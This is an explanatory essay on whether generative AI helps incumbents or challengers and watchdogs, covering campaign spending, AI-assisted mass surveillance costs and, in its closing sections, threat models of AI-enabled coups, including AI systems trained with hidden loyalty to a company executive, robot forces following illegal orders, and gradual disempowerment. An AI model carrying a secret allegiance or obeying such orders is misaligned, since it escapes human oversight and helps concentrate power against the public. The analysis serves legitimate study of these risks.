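# Does generative AI shift power toward incumbents or toward challengers and watchdogs?

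## What the question means and what generative AI makes cheaper

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also read and sort text. Parties, governments, protest movements and newsrooms all use generative AI, and people who study politics disagree about whether it gives more help to those who govern or to those who want to replace them or hold them to account.

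Real cases support both answers. On 29 March 2025, Turkey's main opposition party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), held a rally in Istanbul for the city's jailed mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. The crowd heard a speech in an AI copy of his voice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP holds massive rally in Istanbul*. In July 2026, still in prison, he attacked the judiciary in an AI-generated video aimed at young voters, according to Nazli's *Imamoglu, jailed challenger to Erdogan, given 3 minutes per criminal charge* (2026).

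The Chinese state uses the same kind of model to read what people write online. For some 18 years, an industry of "public opinion" analysts has collected this material and warned its clients, many of them provincial and local governments, about narratives that could cause them trouble. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes how language models are taking over part of this work. Its main evidence is data left on an unsecured server of the search company Baidu. The data includes a prompt for sorting news articles, which is weaker evidence of how officials treat ordinary people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is more relevant to those posts. The company banned a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wrote in the vocabulary of the public security system. They wanted risk assessments of public opinion about protests and help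 designing systems to monitor social media.

### Incumbents, challengers and watchdogs

An incumbent is anyone who holds public office or controls the state, including governments and ruling parties. A challenger is anyone trying to replace an incumbent or force concessions from one, including opposition parties, new candidates and protest movements. A watchdog, such as a newsroom, auditor, election monitor or civic group, checks the powerful without seeking office.

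Incumbent, challenger and watchdog are positions in a particular contest, and one person or party can hold two of them. İmamoğlu is a challenger for the Turkish presidency and, as the elected mayor of Istanbul, a local incumbent. India's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had formed three national governments in a row without winning the state of West Bengal, according to The Wire's *As BJP Breaches Bengal to Consolidate East* (2026). It was the challenger there until May 2026, when it beat a state government that had held office for three terms. Classifying all of the BJP's AI videos as the work of a ruling party would therefore misdescribe the West Bengal contest. Positions also change over time. The Awami League used to govern Bangladesh, but by the 2026 election it could not legally take part, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's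 2026 election* (2026).

Challengers sometimes have more money than incumbents. In the first quarter of 2026, Reform UK, a populist opposition party, raised £9.3 million, excluding public funding, while the governing Labour Party raised £4 million, according to Electoral Commission data reported in *Crypto investors' donations help Farage's Reform UK lead fundraising race* (MacAskill, 2026). Reform received almost £15 million in large donations over the first half of the year, according to openDemocracy's *Who funds Reform?* (2026). So if generative AI mostly helps whoever has more money, in Britain it may well help a challenger. Whether it helps the strong is a different question from whether it helps those in office, and much of the public argument confuses the two.

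### What gets cheaper

Six kinds of work have become much cheaper. Google's current price list for developers shows roughly how cheap some of them are.

- Producing messages. Video costs about 10 cents a second, so a 30-second clip comes to about $3. A picture costs three or four cents.
- Translating. Live speech-to-speech translation covers more than 70 languages at under four cents a minute. An hour-long speech costs a little over $2 per language.
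- Imitating a person, with consent or without it. İmamoğlu's party copied a voice whose owner was on its side. In Bangladesh, AI-generated images and videos showed Khaleda Zia, a former prime minister in poor health, walking about freely.
- Reading and sorting documents, including recordings, which a model can transcribe for about half a cent a minute.
- Holding conversations. Kenyan protesters built a chatbot in 2024 to share information about a tax bill they opposed, and a second one about corrupt politicians, as Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci, in *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, recount.
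- Writing software, which is part of what the accounts that OpenAI banned were after.

AI's ability to read text gets less attention than its ability to make fake videos, but it may matter more. Google charges 30 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) to feed text into Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model sold for high-volume work, and half that for jobs that can wait. At 50 tokens per post, a million social media posts would cost $7.50 to read at the discounted rate, and a five-token label on each would add about $6. This estimate uses list prices and leaves out the instructions to the model, the engineer's wages and the cost of obtaining the posts. Governments used to rely on large numbers of people for this work. Iranian authorities boasted of 42,000 volunteers who monitored speech online, and China's Communist Party recruited thousands of people to sift through the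 internet, according to Freedom House.

A watchdog pays the same 30 cents. Open Knowledge Brasil, a civic group, has been making the official gazettes of Brazilian municipalities machine-readable, and a newsroom can now use plain-language questions to search documents that nobody had time to read.

### What stays scarce

Generative AI does little to lower the cost of reaching an audience. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 on advertising and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 went to advertising and about five cents to the model. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost somewhat, but only about 73 of the 8,253 users who saw that advertisement sent the chatbot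 two messages. The models tested are now well out of date, but newer models do not make advertising cheaper. The cost could change if people turn to chatbots for political talk of their own accord, and chatbot use has grown a lot since the tests.

Parties that already have an audience can avoid this expense. In the Indian state of Bihar, the BJP trains its workers to make AI videos using only free, public tools, according to BOOM's *Loudspeakers to Language Models*. Any rival could do that, but the party's social media head there also has WhatsApp groups for each polling booth, which no free tool can produce. Some challengers have an audience too. In Tamil Nadu, the film star Joseph Vijay already had one when he launched his party, which ousted the state's ruling party just two years later, in 2026, as DW reported.

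Trust is also hard to buy. Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, report a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults from the last weeks before the parliamentary vote. Of those surveyed, 73% had come across AI-generated content on social media, and 90% called its use in politics entirely unacceptable. Disapproval gives only partial protection, since 37% said a manipulated video had misled them at some point, but it does mean that a party's AI-generated videos can damage its reputation.

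Power also depends on legal permission and the physical force behind it. An AI voice let İmamoğlu address a rally but did not get him out of prison. A year after his arrest, he was on trial in a corruption case that could end his presidential bid, and his party was facing what the Cyprus Mail's *Turkish crowds protest in support of jailed Erdogan rival* (2026) calls an "unprecedented judicial crackdown". In Belarus, where repression had driven most of the opposition underground or abroad, the opposition put up a chatbot as a mock candidate in the 2024 parliamentary election. The opposition leader, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, joked that the chatbot "cannot be arrested", but it also could not take a seat in parliament.

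### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose a ruling party used to put out 100 videos a month and its challenger 10, and AI lets each make ten times as many. Both gain in absolute terms, but neither gains relative to the other, because the ratio is still ten to one. Power in a contest depends mostly on that ratio. The contest model also uses it, in a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from its share of total effective effort.

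In mid-June 2025, supporters of the Bangladeshi party Jamaat-e-Islami began posting AI-made campaign videos on Facebook. Toma (2025), writing for the fact-checking outlet Dismislab, reviewed 70 such videos from eleven days of that month. By then, supporters of other parties were also making them, so any lead Jamaat had was short. According to ThePrint, the war rooms of all the main political camps in the Indian state of Kerala were producing such content before the state's 2026 election.

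Equal access to generative AI can still benefit one side more than the other. The same price cut is worth more to a side that could not do the work before. A government that already paid thousands of people to read posts saves money when a model reads them, while a newsroom with a staff of six can do something it could not do at all. But the government can send police to act on what it reads, and the newsroom can only publish. Most of the dispute is about how far these effects offset each other.

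### What would show a shift

Showing that power has shifted requires an observable outcome. Votes are the obvious choice, but they have many causes. Incumbents care most about staying in office, but offices change hands too rarely to reveal much about a technology that is a few years old. Protest can reflect strength or desperation, so its size has to be considered together with what the protesters won. For watchdogs, the outcome is the exposure of wrongdoing and, ideally, some consequence for the wrongdoer.

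Counts of how often each side uses AI are much easier to get than evidence of who gains power from it, but they don't measure that gain. In Hungary's 2026 campaign, Krekó and colleagues judge, the ruling party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content on a scale that no other EU country had seen. The content showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of foreign powers and depicted the horrors of a war that his victory would supposedly bring. A count of AI use would have put Fidesz far ahead, but it lost. The defeat does not prove that the videos were useless, since Fidesz might have done worse without them. Krekó and colleagues also point to a challenger whom voters trusted more than the prime minister, fatigue with government disinformation, and independent media that had built a real audience. One election cannot separate these causes. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*,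 report other scholars' view that talk of generative AI's impact on elections so far has been "overblown". That view faces the same problem, because a lack of visible damage is weak evidence when so few people have a way of measuring the effect.

### Evidence from older technologies

Much of the best causal evidence on technology and political power comes from natural experiments, which use chance variation in the world, such as the weather, in place of random assignment. If rain keeps protesters home in one town but not in a similar town nearby, researchers can attribute later differences between the towns to the protest, because nobody chose where it rained.

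Studies of this kind take years of data, so most of them cover facial recognition and social media rather than generative AI. Facial recognition matches a face on camera against a set of known faces. It doesn't generate content, and it needs a network of cameras, which police forces have and opposition parties don't. Research on it can show what happens when one side has a tool, but is much less informative about a tool that both sides can pay to use. Social media let people publish cheaply and also connected them to an audience, while generative AI does only the first. A finding that social platforms helped a protest grow should therefore apply only partly to generative AI.

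Monitoring software is a closer precedent, but it too differs from generative AI. Just Security noted that older tools for watching social media often matched keywords and could confuse a threat with a conversation about a video game. A language model uses the rest of the sentence as context. ACLU of Florida's *Will ChatGPT Revolutionize Surveillance?* describes an early trial in which the writer had ChatGPT rate how favourable published letters to the editor were toward the whistleblower Edward Snowden, and found it quite accurate. Watchdogs also benefit from this ability. Their earlier systems needed data in fixed formats, such as officials' expense claims, but Kerley and colleagues expect the newer models to let them analyse speeches, articles and other free text. Past results from monitoring tools probably understate what both sides can now do.

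### Democracies and autocracies

George and Klaus cite a count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. In a democracy, an election can remove the government, courts can rule against it, and critics can normally expect to stay out of jail. In an autocracy, the government decides who may run for office, the courts tend to serve it, and it can use force against people who object. Many countries fall in between. In Turkey, the opposition wins elections in big cities, but prosecutors then bring cases against its mayors. Human Rights Watch's *Leading Opponent of Erdogan on Trial* (2026) lists a series of cases against İmamoğlu, some of them over ordinary political speeches.

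Which outcomes are worth watching depends on the regime. Vote shares show what campaigns achieved in Hungary, but they show very little in Belarus, where one has to look at protest and whether the ruler stays in power. The regime also affects what happens when AI makes it cheaper for governments to read people's posts, though democracies read them too. The US Department of Homeland Security has confirmed that it uses digital tools to analyse the social media of people applying for visas or green cards, according to Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance*. Those applicants cannot vote the government out, but they can at least hope for an independent judge, which a protester named in a Chinese risk assessment cannot count on.

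## The case that challengers and watchdogs gain

People who expect generative AI to help challengers and watchdogs mostly argue from a shortage of staff. The argument goes like this:

1. Challengers and watchdogs usually have less money than the people they are up against, so they employ fewer skilled people.
2. Generative AI does some of the work of those people, such as speechwriters, translators, video editors and analysts.
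3. An organisation's first speechwriter or analyst adds more than its hundredth.
4. So the same amount of AI adds more to the weaker side.

Suppose a challenger has one person writing and researching, the incumbent has 100, and AI does the work of one more person for each of them. The challenger goes from 1 to 2 and the incumbent from 100 to 101. In the simplest contest model, the challenger's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so it nearly doubles but stays low, rising from 1 in 101 (about 1%) to 2 in 103 (about 1.9%).

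On this view, AI removes most of a richer incumbent's lead in drafting and translation, even if the incumbent uses more AI than the challenger. A campaign needs only so many speeches, and once both sides can draft and translate as much as they like for a few hundred dollars, spending more on those tasks adds very little.

This argument assumes that AI adds labour. If AI instead makes every existing employee twice as productive, the ratio stays at 1 to 100 and the challenger is no better placed. Accounts of campaign work support both possibilities. Brookings' *How AI will transform the 2024 elections*, an early version of the argument, describes added labour, with AI letting campaigns respond instantly "without having to rely on highly-paid consultants or expert videographers". But a spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a well-staffed organisation that works to elect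 Republican senators, told NOTUS that campaigns still need talented operatives and that AI "maximizes that same operative's abilities", saving thousands of dollars and sometimes days of work.

*How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work* (Sifry, 2024) describes Ashley, an AI caller that spoke more than 20 languages and worked for Shamaine Daniels, an underdog candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania. Sifry thought such callers could help make races more even, but he also pointed out that a rich candidate with no real supporters "could buy an army of these things". Volunteers are one of the few resources that a popular but poor candidate has more of than a rich one, so software that replaces them may hurt the poorer candidate.

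### Speed, arrest and novelty

Small groups can start using a new tool the day they hear of it, while a ministry or a national party has to settle contracts and data rules first. Kenya's protesters built their chatbots during a fight over a tax bill. In some American states, the Democratic Party gave only incumbents access to VAN, its voter-tracking software. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party, built an alternative in response, and by early 2024, as Sifry recounts, a joint venture was offering an AI version that writes campaign strategy and calls voters. Two years later, the Democratic National Committee still barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

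But the Republicans, who held the White House, adopted AI quickly. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Republican campaigns and allied groups accounted for 81% of the 220 AI-made advertisements that researchers had found by 11 October 2026, and for 88% of the spending on them. Travis Ridout co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, the university group that counted the ads. He attributes the gap to the party's more favourable view of AI, which has nothing to do with size or bureaucracy. The group's published totals don't separate incumbents from challengers, so they don't show who adopted AI first in individual races. Any head start is probably short, as Jamaat-e-Islami's seems to have been in Bangladesh.

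Unlike the other advantages, an artificial spokesman is of little use to governments. Nobody can jail the Belarusian opposition's chatbot candidate, and a cloned voice let Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, address supporters from prison. This is the most one-sided of the advantages, but it applies only where governments lock up their opponents, and police there can still arrest the people who run the software.

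A novel use of AI also gets a campaign news coverage that it would otherwise have to pay for. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier on Security, October 2025), gives several examples. Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, made heavy use of AI avatars and beat Joe Biden in the 2024 primary in American Samoa, where fewer than 100 people voted. Daniels made news as the first candidate with a conversational AI robocaller. When Congressman Don Beyer declined a debate in 2024, two long-shot challengers debated an AI avatar of him. More recently, a viral AI video showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman. Jackson (2026) suggests in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that the video may have set the tone for the year.

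Only one candidate can be the first to do something, though. Schneier and Sanders expected voters to be "desensitized" by 2026, after years of AI memes from the White House's account. Attention can also be negative. In a March 2026 Marist survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterm elections.

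### Who holds the view

Schneier and Sanders think that AI will make "the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats". These candidates normally get neither money nor professional help, so the staffing argument fits them well. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, coded 1.4 million campaign transactions from 2004 to 2016 and found that the candidates in a safe House seat spent a combined average of about $500,000, compared with more than $2.5 million in the closest races.

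Schneier and Sanders say nobody can be sure whether AI helps challengers overall. The "most ominous sign" they see is that the Trump administration may use AI to monitor and punish political speech online. This is a serious reservation, because a challenger who gets free help writing speeches may still lose out if the government can cheaply find and punish the challenger's supporters.

Beth Kerley argues that civic groups gain from AI because it helps "resource-strapped organizations to do more with less" and lets them do things they could not do before. For example, software that carries out several steps by itself could do part of the work of filing freedom of information requests. Her essay opens Kerley and colleagues (2024), a collection from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democratic groups abroad.

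Kerley's doubts are mostly about data and capacity. Companies and governments have an advantage in building tools because they hold large datasets that civic groups cannot see. Few civic groups could afford to train a language model, so they depend on commercial ones, which were not designed for civic work and are often poorly suited to use outside rich countries. Some image generators, trained on data with too few women in politics, depict only men as candidates and election officials. Kerley also warns that building a custom tool for a single project can take longer than doing the work by hand.

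Campaign professionals are more confident, though some have a commercial interest. David Naffis, who wrote Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), runs Adwave, which sells television advertising to local campaigns. Lionel Rainey, a political consultant, helped make a Louisiana advertisement in which AI generated everything except the shots of the candidate and his family. It cost far less than a traditional advertisement, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Talk 107.3's *AI Political Ads Hit Louisiana Campaign Trail as 2026 Races Heat Up* (2026). But a small, skilled team still spent several days on it, so a candidate with no staff could not simply have done the same.

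Mark Meckler, who runs the advocacy group Convention of States Action, makes the boldest claim. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, he says that a candidate who learns to use AI well can make a commercial "just as good as the candidate that has $50 million in the bank". Meckler doesn't sell advertising, but he is hostile to political consultants, whom he calls a "cancer". But the same article reports that only one of 20 candidates with funding linked to AI interests lost in the Texas and North Carolina primaries. Donors like to back likely winners, so this doesn't prove that the money worked, but it gives no reason to think money has stopped mattering.

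### What campaigns spend their money on

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that challengers were losing because they could not make good commercials. Meckler may well be right about the quality of the commercials, but that would not show why challengers were losing.

Martin and Peskowitz (2017), in *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns*, compared what candidates for Congress paid media consultants in the 2010, 2012 and 2014 elections with estimates of what their television airtime cost. Airtime alone took just over a quarter of all campaign spending, and airtime plus the consultants' costs took 47%. The difference, about a fifth of spending, also covers the consultants' overheads and profit, so it is roughly the most that production could have cost.

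Even if AI did all of a campaign's consultants' work for free, the campaign would save about a fifth of its budget and still have to pay for all of its airtime, and its opponent would save too. A candidate with $200,000 would free up about $40,000, and one with $2.5 million would free up about $500,000. The richer candidate would still have 12.5 times as much to spend.

On average, campaigns paid consultants between $1.41 and $1.44 for each dollar of airtime, and Martin and Peskowitz found no significant difference between challengers and incumbents. But inexperienced candidates paid more. When the same candidates ran again, the consultants' markup was about 38% lower. Cutting out consultants should therefore help newcomers a bit more than veterans. It might help wealthy donors most, because many of them advertise through outside groups called political action committees, which paid at least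 $2.51 for each dollar of airtime.

In close races, advertising takes up even more of the budget. It made up over three-quarters of the average candidate's general-election spending in the R Street Institute's data, and challengers divided their money almost exactly as incumbents did. The 2026 figures are far larger. In the Ohio Senate race, campaigns and outside groups spent just over $100 million on advertising in two weeks, with outside groups paying 82% of it, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). An AI-generated clip can cost a few dollars to make, but the $137 million spent on showing 220 AI-made ads comes to more than $600,000 each. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that this total is an undercount because campaigns often don't disclose that they used AI.

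Cheaper production has not made elections cheaper. AdImpact, a tracking firm, projected $11.6 billion of political advertising for the 2026 cycle, up from $8.9 billion in the 2022 midterms, TV Technology reported. Many things drive that total. But if everyone can make a good advertisement, the contest depends more on who can afford to show it, which favours the candidate with more money.

The argument is stronger for small races. Making an advertisement costs about the same however few people see it, so production takes up the largest share of the budget in the smallest campaigns. Naffis says that a state assembly candidate with a total budget of $200,000 often couldn't justify the cost of producing two television spots, whereas basic production now costs hundreds of dollars. In an example on Adwave's website, showing an advertisement once to 100,000 viewers costs $2,500. If those figures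 are about right, production costs did keep some local candidates off television. The figures come from a company that wants local candidates to buy television advertising, but even Naffis warns that a small budget spread over too large an area tends to fail.

Safe-seat challengers may also benefit from campaign advice from language models. In the R Street Institute's data, they seemed to overspend on lawn signs and bumper stickers and underspend on fundraising, compared with the incumbents they faced. They appear to have lacked good advice, and a language model can give passable advice for almost nothing.

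Cheap production also helps attackers, and their target may be the weaker side. In 2022, an outside group ran a deepfake advertisement against Adrian Perkins, who was running for re-election as mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana. He didn't have the money or staff to counter it and thinks it was one reason he lost, according to ABC 17 News' *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns*. Perkins was the incumbent, so in one sense the challengers' side gained. But his shortage of money hurt him, and challengers have that problem more often.

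Most of this objection doesn't apply to watchdogs, because they don't need to buy airtime. Much of their cost is paying skilled people to read documents, which language models do cheaply. The staffing argument is therefore stronger for a small newsroom than for a Senate candidate, though it weakens when the newsroom needs documents that the government won't release.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, several things should happen that later evidence can check.

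- Money should matter less. Meckler expects "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries", and more generally the link between spending and votes should weaken.
- Challengers should gain most in local races and safe seats, and least in big Senate races, where both sides already employ professionals. Most safe-seat challengers will still lose, so their share of the vote is a better test than the number of seats they win.
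- Small newsrooms and civic groups should expose wrongdoing that only large organisations had the staff to find before.
- Opposition leaders in prison or exile should keep audiences that they would otherwise have lost.
- The gains should last after incumbents adopt the same tools. If they disappear as soon as the other side catches up, they came from speed or novelty, and the staffing argument is wrong.

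## The case that states and ruling parties gain

Governments run short of staff too. Even a security service with tens of thousands of employees has too few to read everything a population writes, so cheap AI tools that read text could help the service at least as much as they help a six-person newsroom.

People who expect incumbents to gain make two independent arguments. The reading argument is about tools that governments can buy today. The cooperation argument is about far more capable AI, which could do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers every ruler needs.

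### From surveillance to spying

*AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they met, from spying, which records what they said. The internet made surveillance much easier, because phones record locations and card companies record purchases. Spying still took a lot of labour, because somebody had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Schneier expects AI to remove this limit by summarising millions of conversations and sorting them by topic. A government that has kept the recordings can also search them for everyone who talked last month about going to a protest, for example.

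Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains how language models could weaken a legal safeguard. Under one American surveillance programme, analysts leave a record whenever they search for an American by name or email address. But an analyst can ask a language model who is organising a protest without typing anyone's name, so the question leaves no such record. The answer may include someone whose messages never use the word "protest".

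### What it costs to read a country's messages

Suppose a government can already collect every text message its citizens send. The following assumptions are rough, but the result doesn't depend much on any one of them.

- Ten million adults each send 40 messages a day, which makes 400 million messages.
- A human reader needs five seconds to read and label a message, works eight hours a day, five days a week, and costs $10,000 a year.
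- Reading and labelling a million messages costs about $13.50 at Google's discounted price, as in the earlier estimate for social media posts. That allows 50 tokens per message, now including its share of the instructions to the model, and five for the label.

| | Human readers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Daily workload | 33 million minutes of reading | 22 billion tokens |
| Readers on duty each day | about 69,000 | none |
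| Readers employed | about 97,000 | none |
| Cost per day | about $2.7 million | about $5,400 |
| Cost per year | about $970 million | about $2 million |

The model costs about one five-hundredth as much. Even at ten times the assumed cost, it would come to only $20 million a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of engineers, storage and obtaining the messages. Google might well refuse such a customer, but a government can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

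Few governments would have hired 97,000 readers. Most would have read the messages of only a few thousand suspects. So generative AI matters mainly because it lets a government watch more people, and much less because it saves money.

The model's mistakes would bring back some of the labor it saves. If it wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would raise four million false alarms a day, and checking each for one minute would take almost 12,000 employees. The government could instead use a better model, at ten times the price, to recheck the flagged messages for about $540 a day, though some errors would remain.

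Speech costs more to process than text. According to Just Security, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, once recorded nearly every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. If each person there spends about five minutes a day on the phone, which is a guess, the total is about two million minutes a day. Transcribing those calls at Google's price would cost about $10,000 a day, while listening to them would take nearly 6,000 full-time employees.

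### Data, budgets and compulsion

A newsroom can rent the same model as a state at the same price, but it doesn't have 400 million private messages to feed into it. This is the main reason to think that using AI to read messages in bulk helps states more than watchdogs. In 2025, the NSA had almost 350,000 foreign targets under a single legal authority, and it also collects what Americans write to those targets. The FBI has searched databases containing these messages for information about Americans millions of times. A court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors. The FBI didn't need generative AI for those searches, but the searches are a reason to doubt that officials in a democracy would leave protesters alone if searching became easier.

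Governments can also buy data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* warns that language models make it faster and easier to infer Americans' beliefs and associations from records about large populations.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six state AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese policing platform. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary significantly between types of regime. Agencies reused administrative data for policing, rules failed to deter misuse, and the people responsible for checking the systems' output often didn't. The six cases were chosen partly because public documents existed, so they can't show how common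 these features are. Most of the systems recognise faces or licence plates, or score people for risk, so the findings about data and oversight apply better to language models than the findings about the technology itself do.

AI may also help a government act on what it reads. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers selectively against opponents. For instance, a tax office that can audit one business in a hundred today could examine every company owned by an opposition donor.

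States can also pressure the companies that make the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for mass surveillance of Americans. The company lost its government contract over the dispute, which also led to a legal battle over its designation as a national security threat, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). The military still used Anthropic's AI in a major operation in the Middle East, WBUR (2026) reported.

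The argument that generative AI helps governments read people's messages has limits. Many people now use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to read a message. A government that cannot get around the encryption has much less to feed into its model, so collecting messages may now be harder than reading them. People who know that the government reads their messages also censor themselves, so it learns less from what they write. In a working democracy, the governing party isn't supposed to see what the security services collect, so the argument supports gains for states more strongly than gains for ruling parties, except where the party has taken control of the services.

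Another problem is that a model's accuracy is hard to check. Just Security notes that if a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack. This should worry an agency that has to justify its actions in court, but it may not matter to a secret police force that mainly wants to frighten people.

### Why rulers need other people

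The cooperation argument starts from the fact that no ruler can police, tax and administer a country alone. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall, and workers can strike. In 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office the following year.

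Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan provide the best-known evidence in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because they attract more people from more parts of society, which makes it easier to win over the ruler's own supporters. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides.

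This correlation probably overstates how much defections matter, because soldiers also abandon a ruler who already seems likely to fall. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth put their success rate since 2010 at under 34%. That decline came before generative AI, so rulers have other ways of surviving mass protest.

Some rulers have already found substitutes for unwilling soldiers. In 2011, Bahrain's monarchy, whose police included many foreign recruits, put down mass protests after Saudi Arabia sent troops to support it. An AI force would take this approach further because it would have no personal ties to the protesters.

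Coups depend on cooperation in a different way, because they need other troops not to intervene. Davidson and colleagues cite research reporting that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Both groups succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. A plotter with AI weapons might therefore need to control only a small part of a country's forces, as long as the other units hesitated.

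### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Writing in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could seize power using AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They say such AI was far beyond what existed at the time.

One way rulers could gain power is through AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. In a civilian version, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts, under pressure from the president, allow the systems to stay.

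A second route is hidden loyalty. An executive at an AI company could instruct its models to build a secret allegiance to the executive into the next generation, which would pass it on until an army bought systems that obey the executive. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about the models' intentions, but Davidson and colleagues call this deception basic and easy to discover. For now, hiding such a loyalty in a leading model would take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. That protection would disappear if AI systems took over the development work and nobody else saw it.

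A third route is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-level AI workers. The estimate is rough, but even one million would be a large staff for one person. These AI workers could plan a political strategy, write propaganda, look for constitutional loopholes or break into military computers.

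These routes benefit different people. Robots that obey the head of state help an incumbent, but a company executive with an army secretly loyal to them could overthrow one. The cooperation argument is therefore mainly about concentration of power, meaning a lasting shift of control to a few people who no longer need the consent or labour of others. Those people may or may not already be in office.

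In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares the worry that a drone army would need too few "fingers on the button". He ranks the threats by severity, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He has an interest in this ranking because Chinese laboratories compete with his, though he includes companies like his own.

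### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but doesn't assume that anyone tries to seize power. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because states need their citizens. If AI does more of the work, states will need citizens less in three areas.

- Taxes. Governments that live off wages have a reason to keep people educated and productive. If most revenue comes from the profits of AI, that reason weakens.
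- Security forces. A government cannot mistreat the people from whom it recruits its police and soldiers too badly. Automated forces remove this limit, and better prediction could let them stop unrest before it starts.
- Law. People now write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion when they do so. AI could take over much of this work and make the law too complex for citizens to follow.

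Each decision to automate can look sensible at the time. A ministry does it to save money, an army to keep up with a rival, and a company to avoid losing customers. Even a remedy such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income can make things worse, because people then rely for money on a state that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al. both compare this with rentier states, which live mostly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the tax part of the argument, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. If that is the reason, countries that have strong elections and courts before AI takes over most work have a better chance of keeping them.

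In this account, incumbents gain only for a while. Politicians come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and eventually their own decisions matter little. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, whether or not they say so. If progress stalled while governments still needed large numbers of people, most of this process would stall too.

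### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that AI agents still need people to direct them. Somebody has to decide whom to assess before an agent drafts a tax assessment, and that person can refuse. Improving AI weakens this reply most directly. Early in 2026, Amodei wrote that AI, which two years before could hardly finish a single line of a program, now did nearly all the programming for some people, among them some of Anthropic's own engineers. Code is easier to check than a police investigation, so this progress does not prove that agents could run a ministry without help. But a ruler doesn't have to replace everyone. If 50 supervisors can do the work of 5,000 clerks, the ruler has far fewer people to keep loyal.

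The reply is stronger for physical work, so riot police will probably keep the power to refuse orders longer than clerks will. Davidson and colleagues say that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks, though they also quote a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

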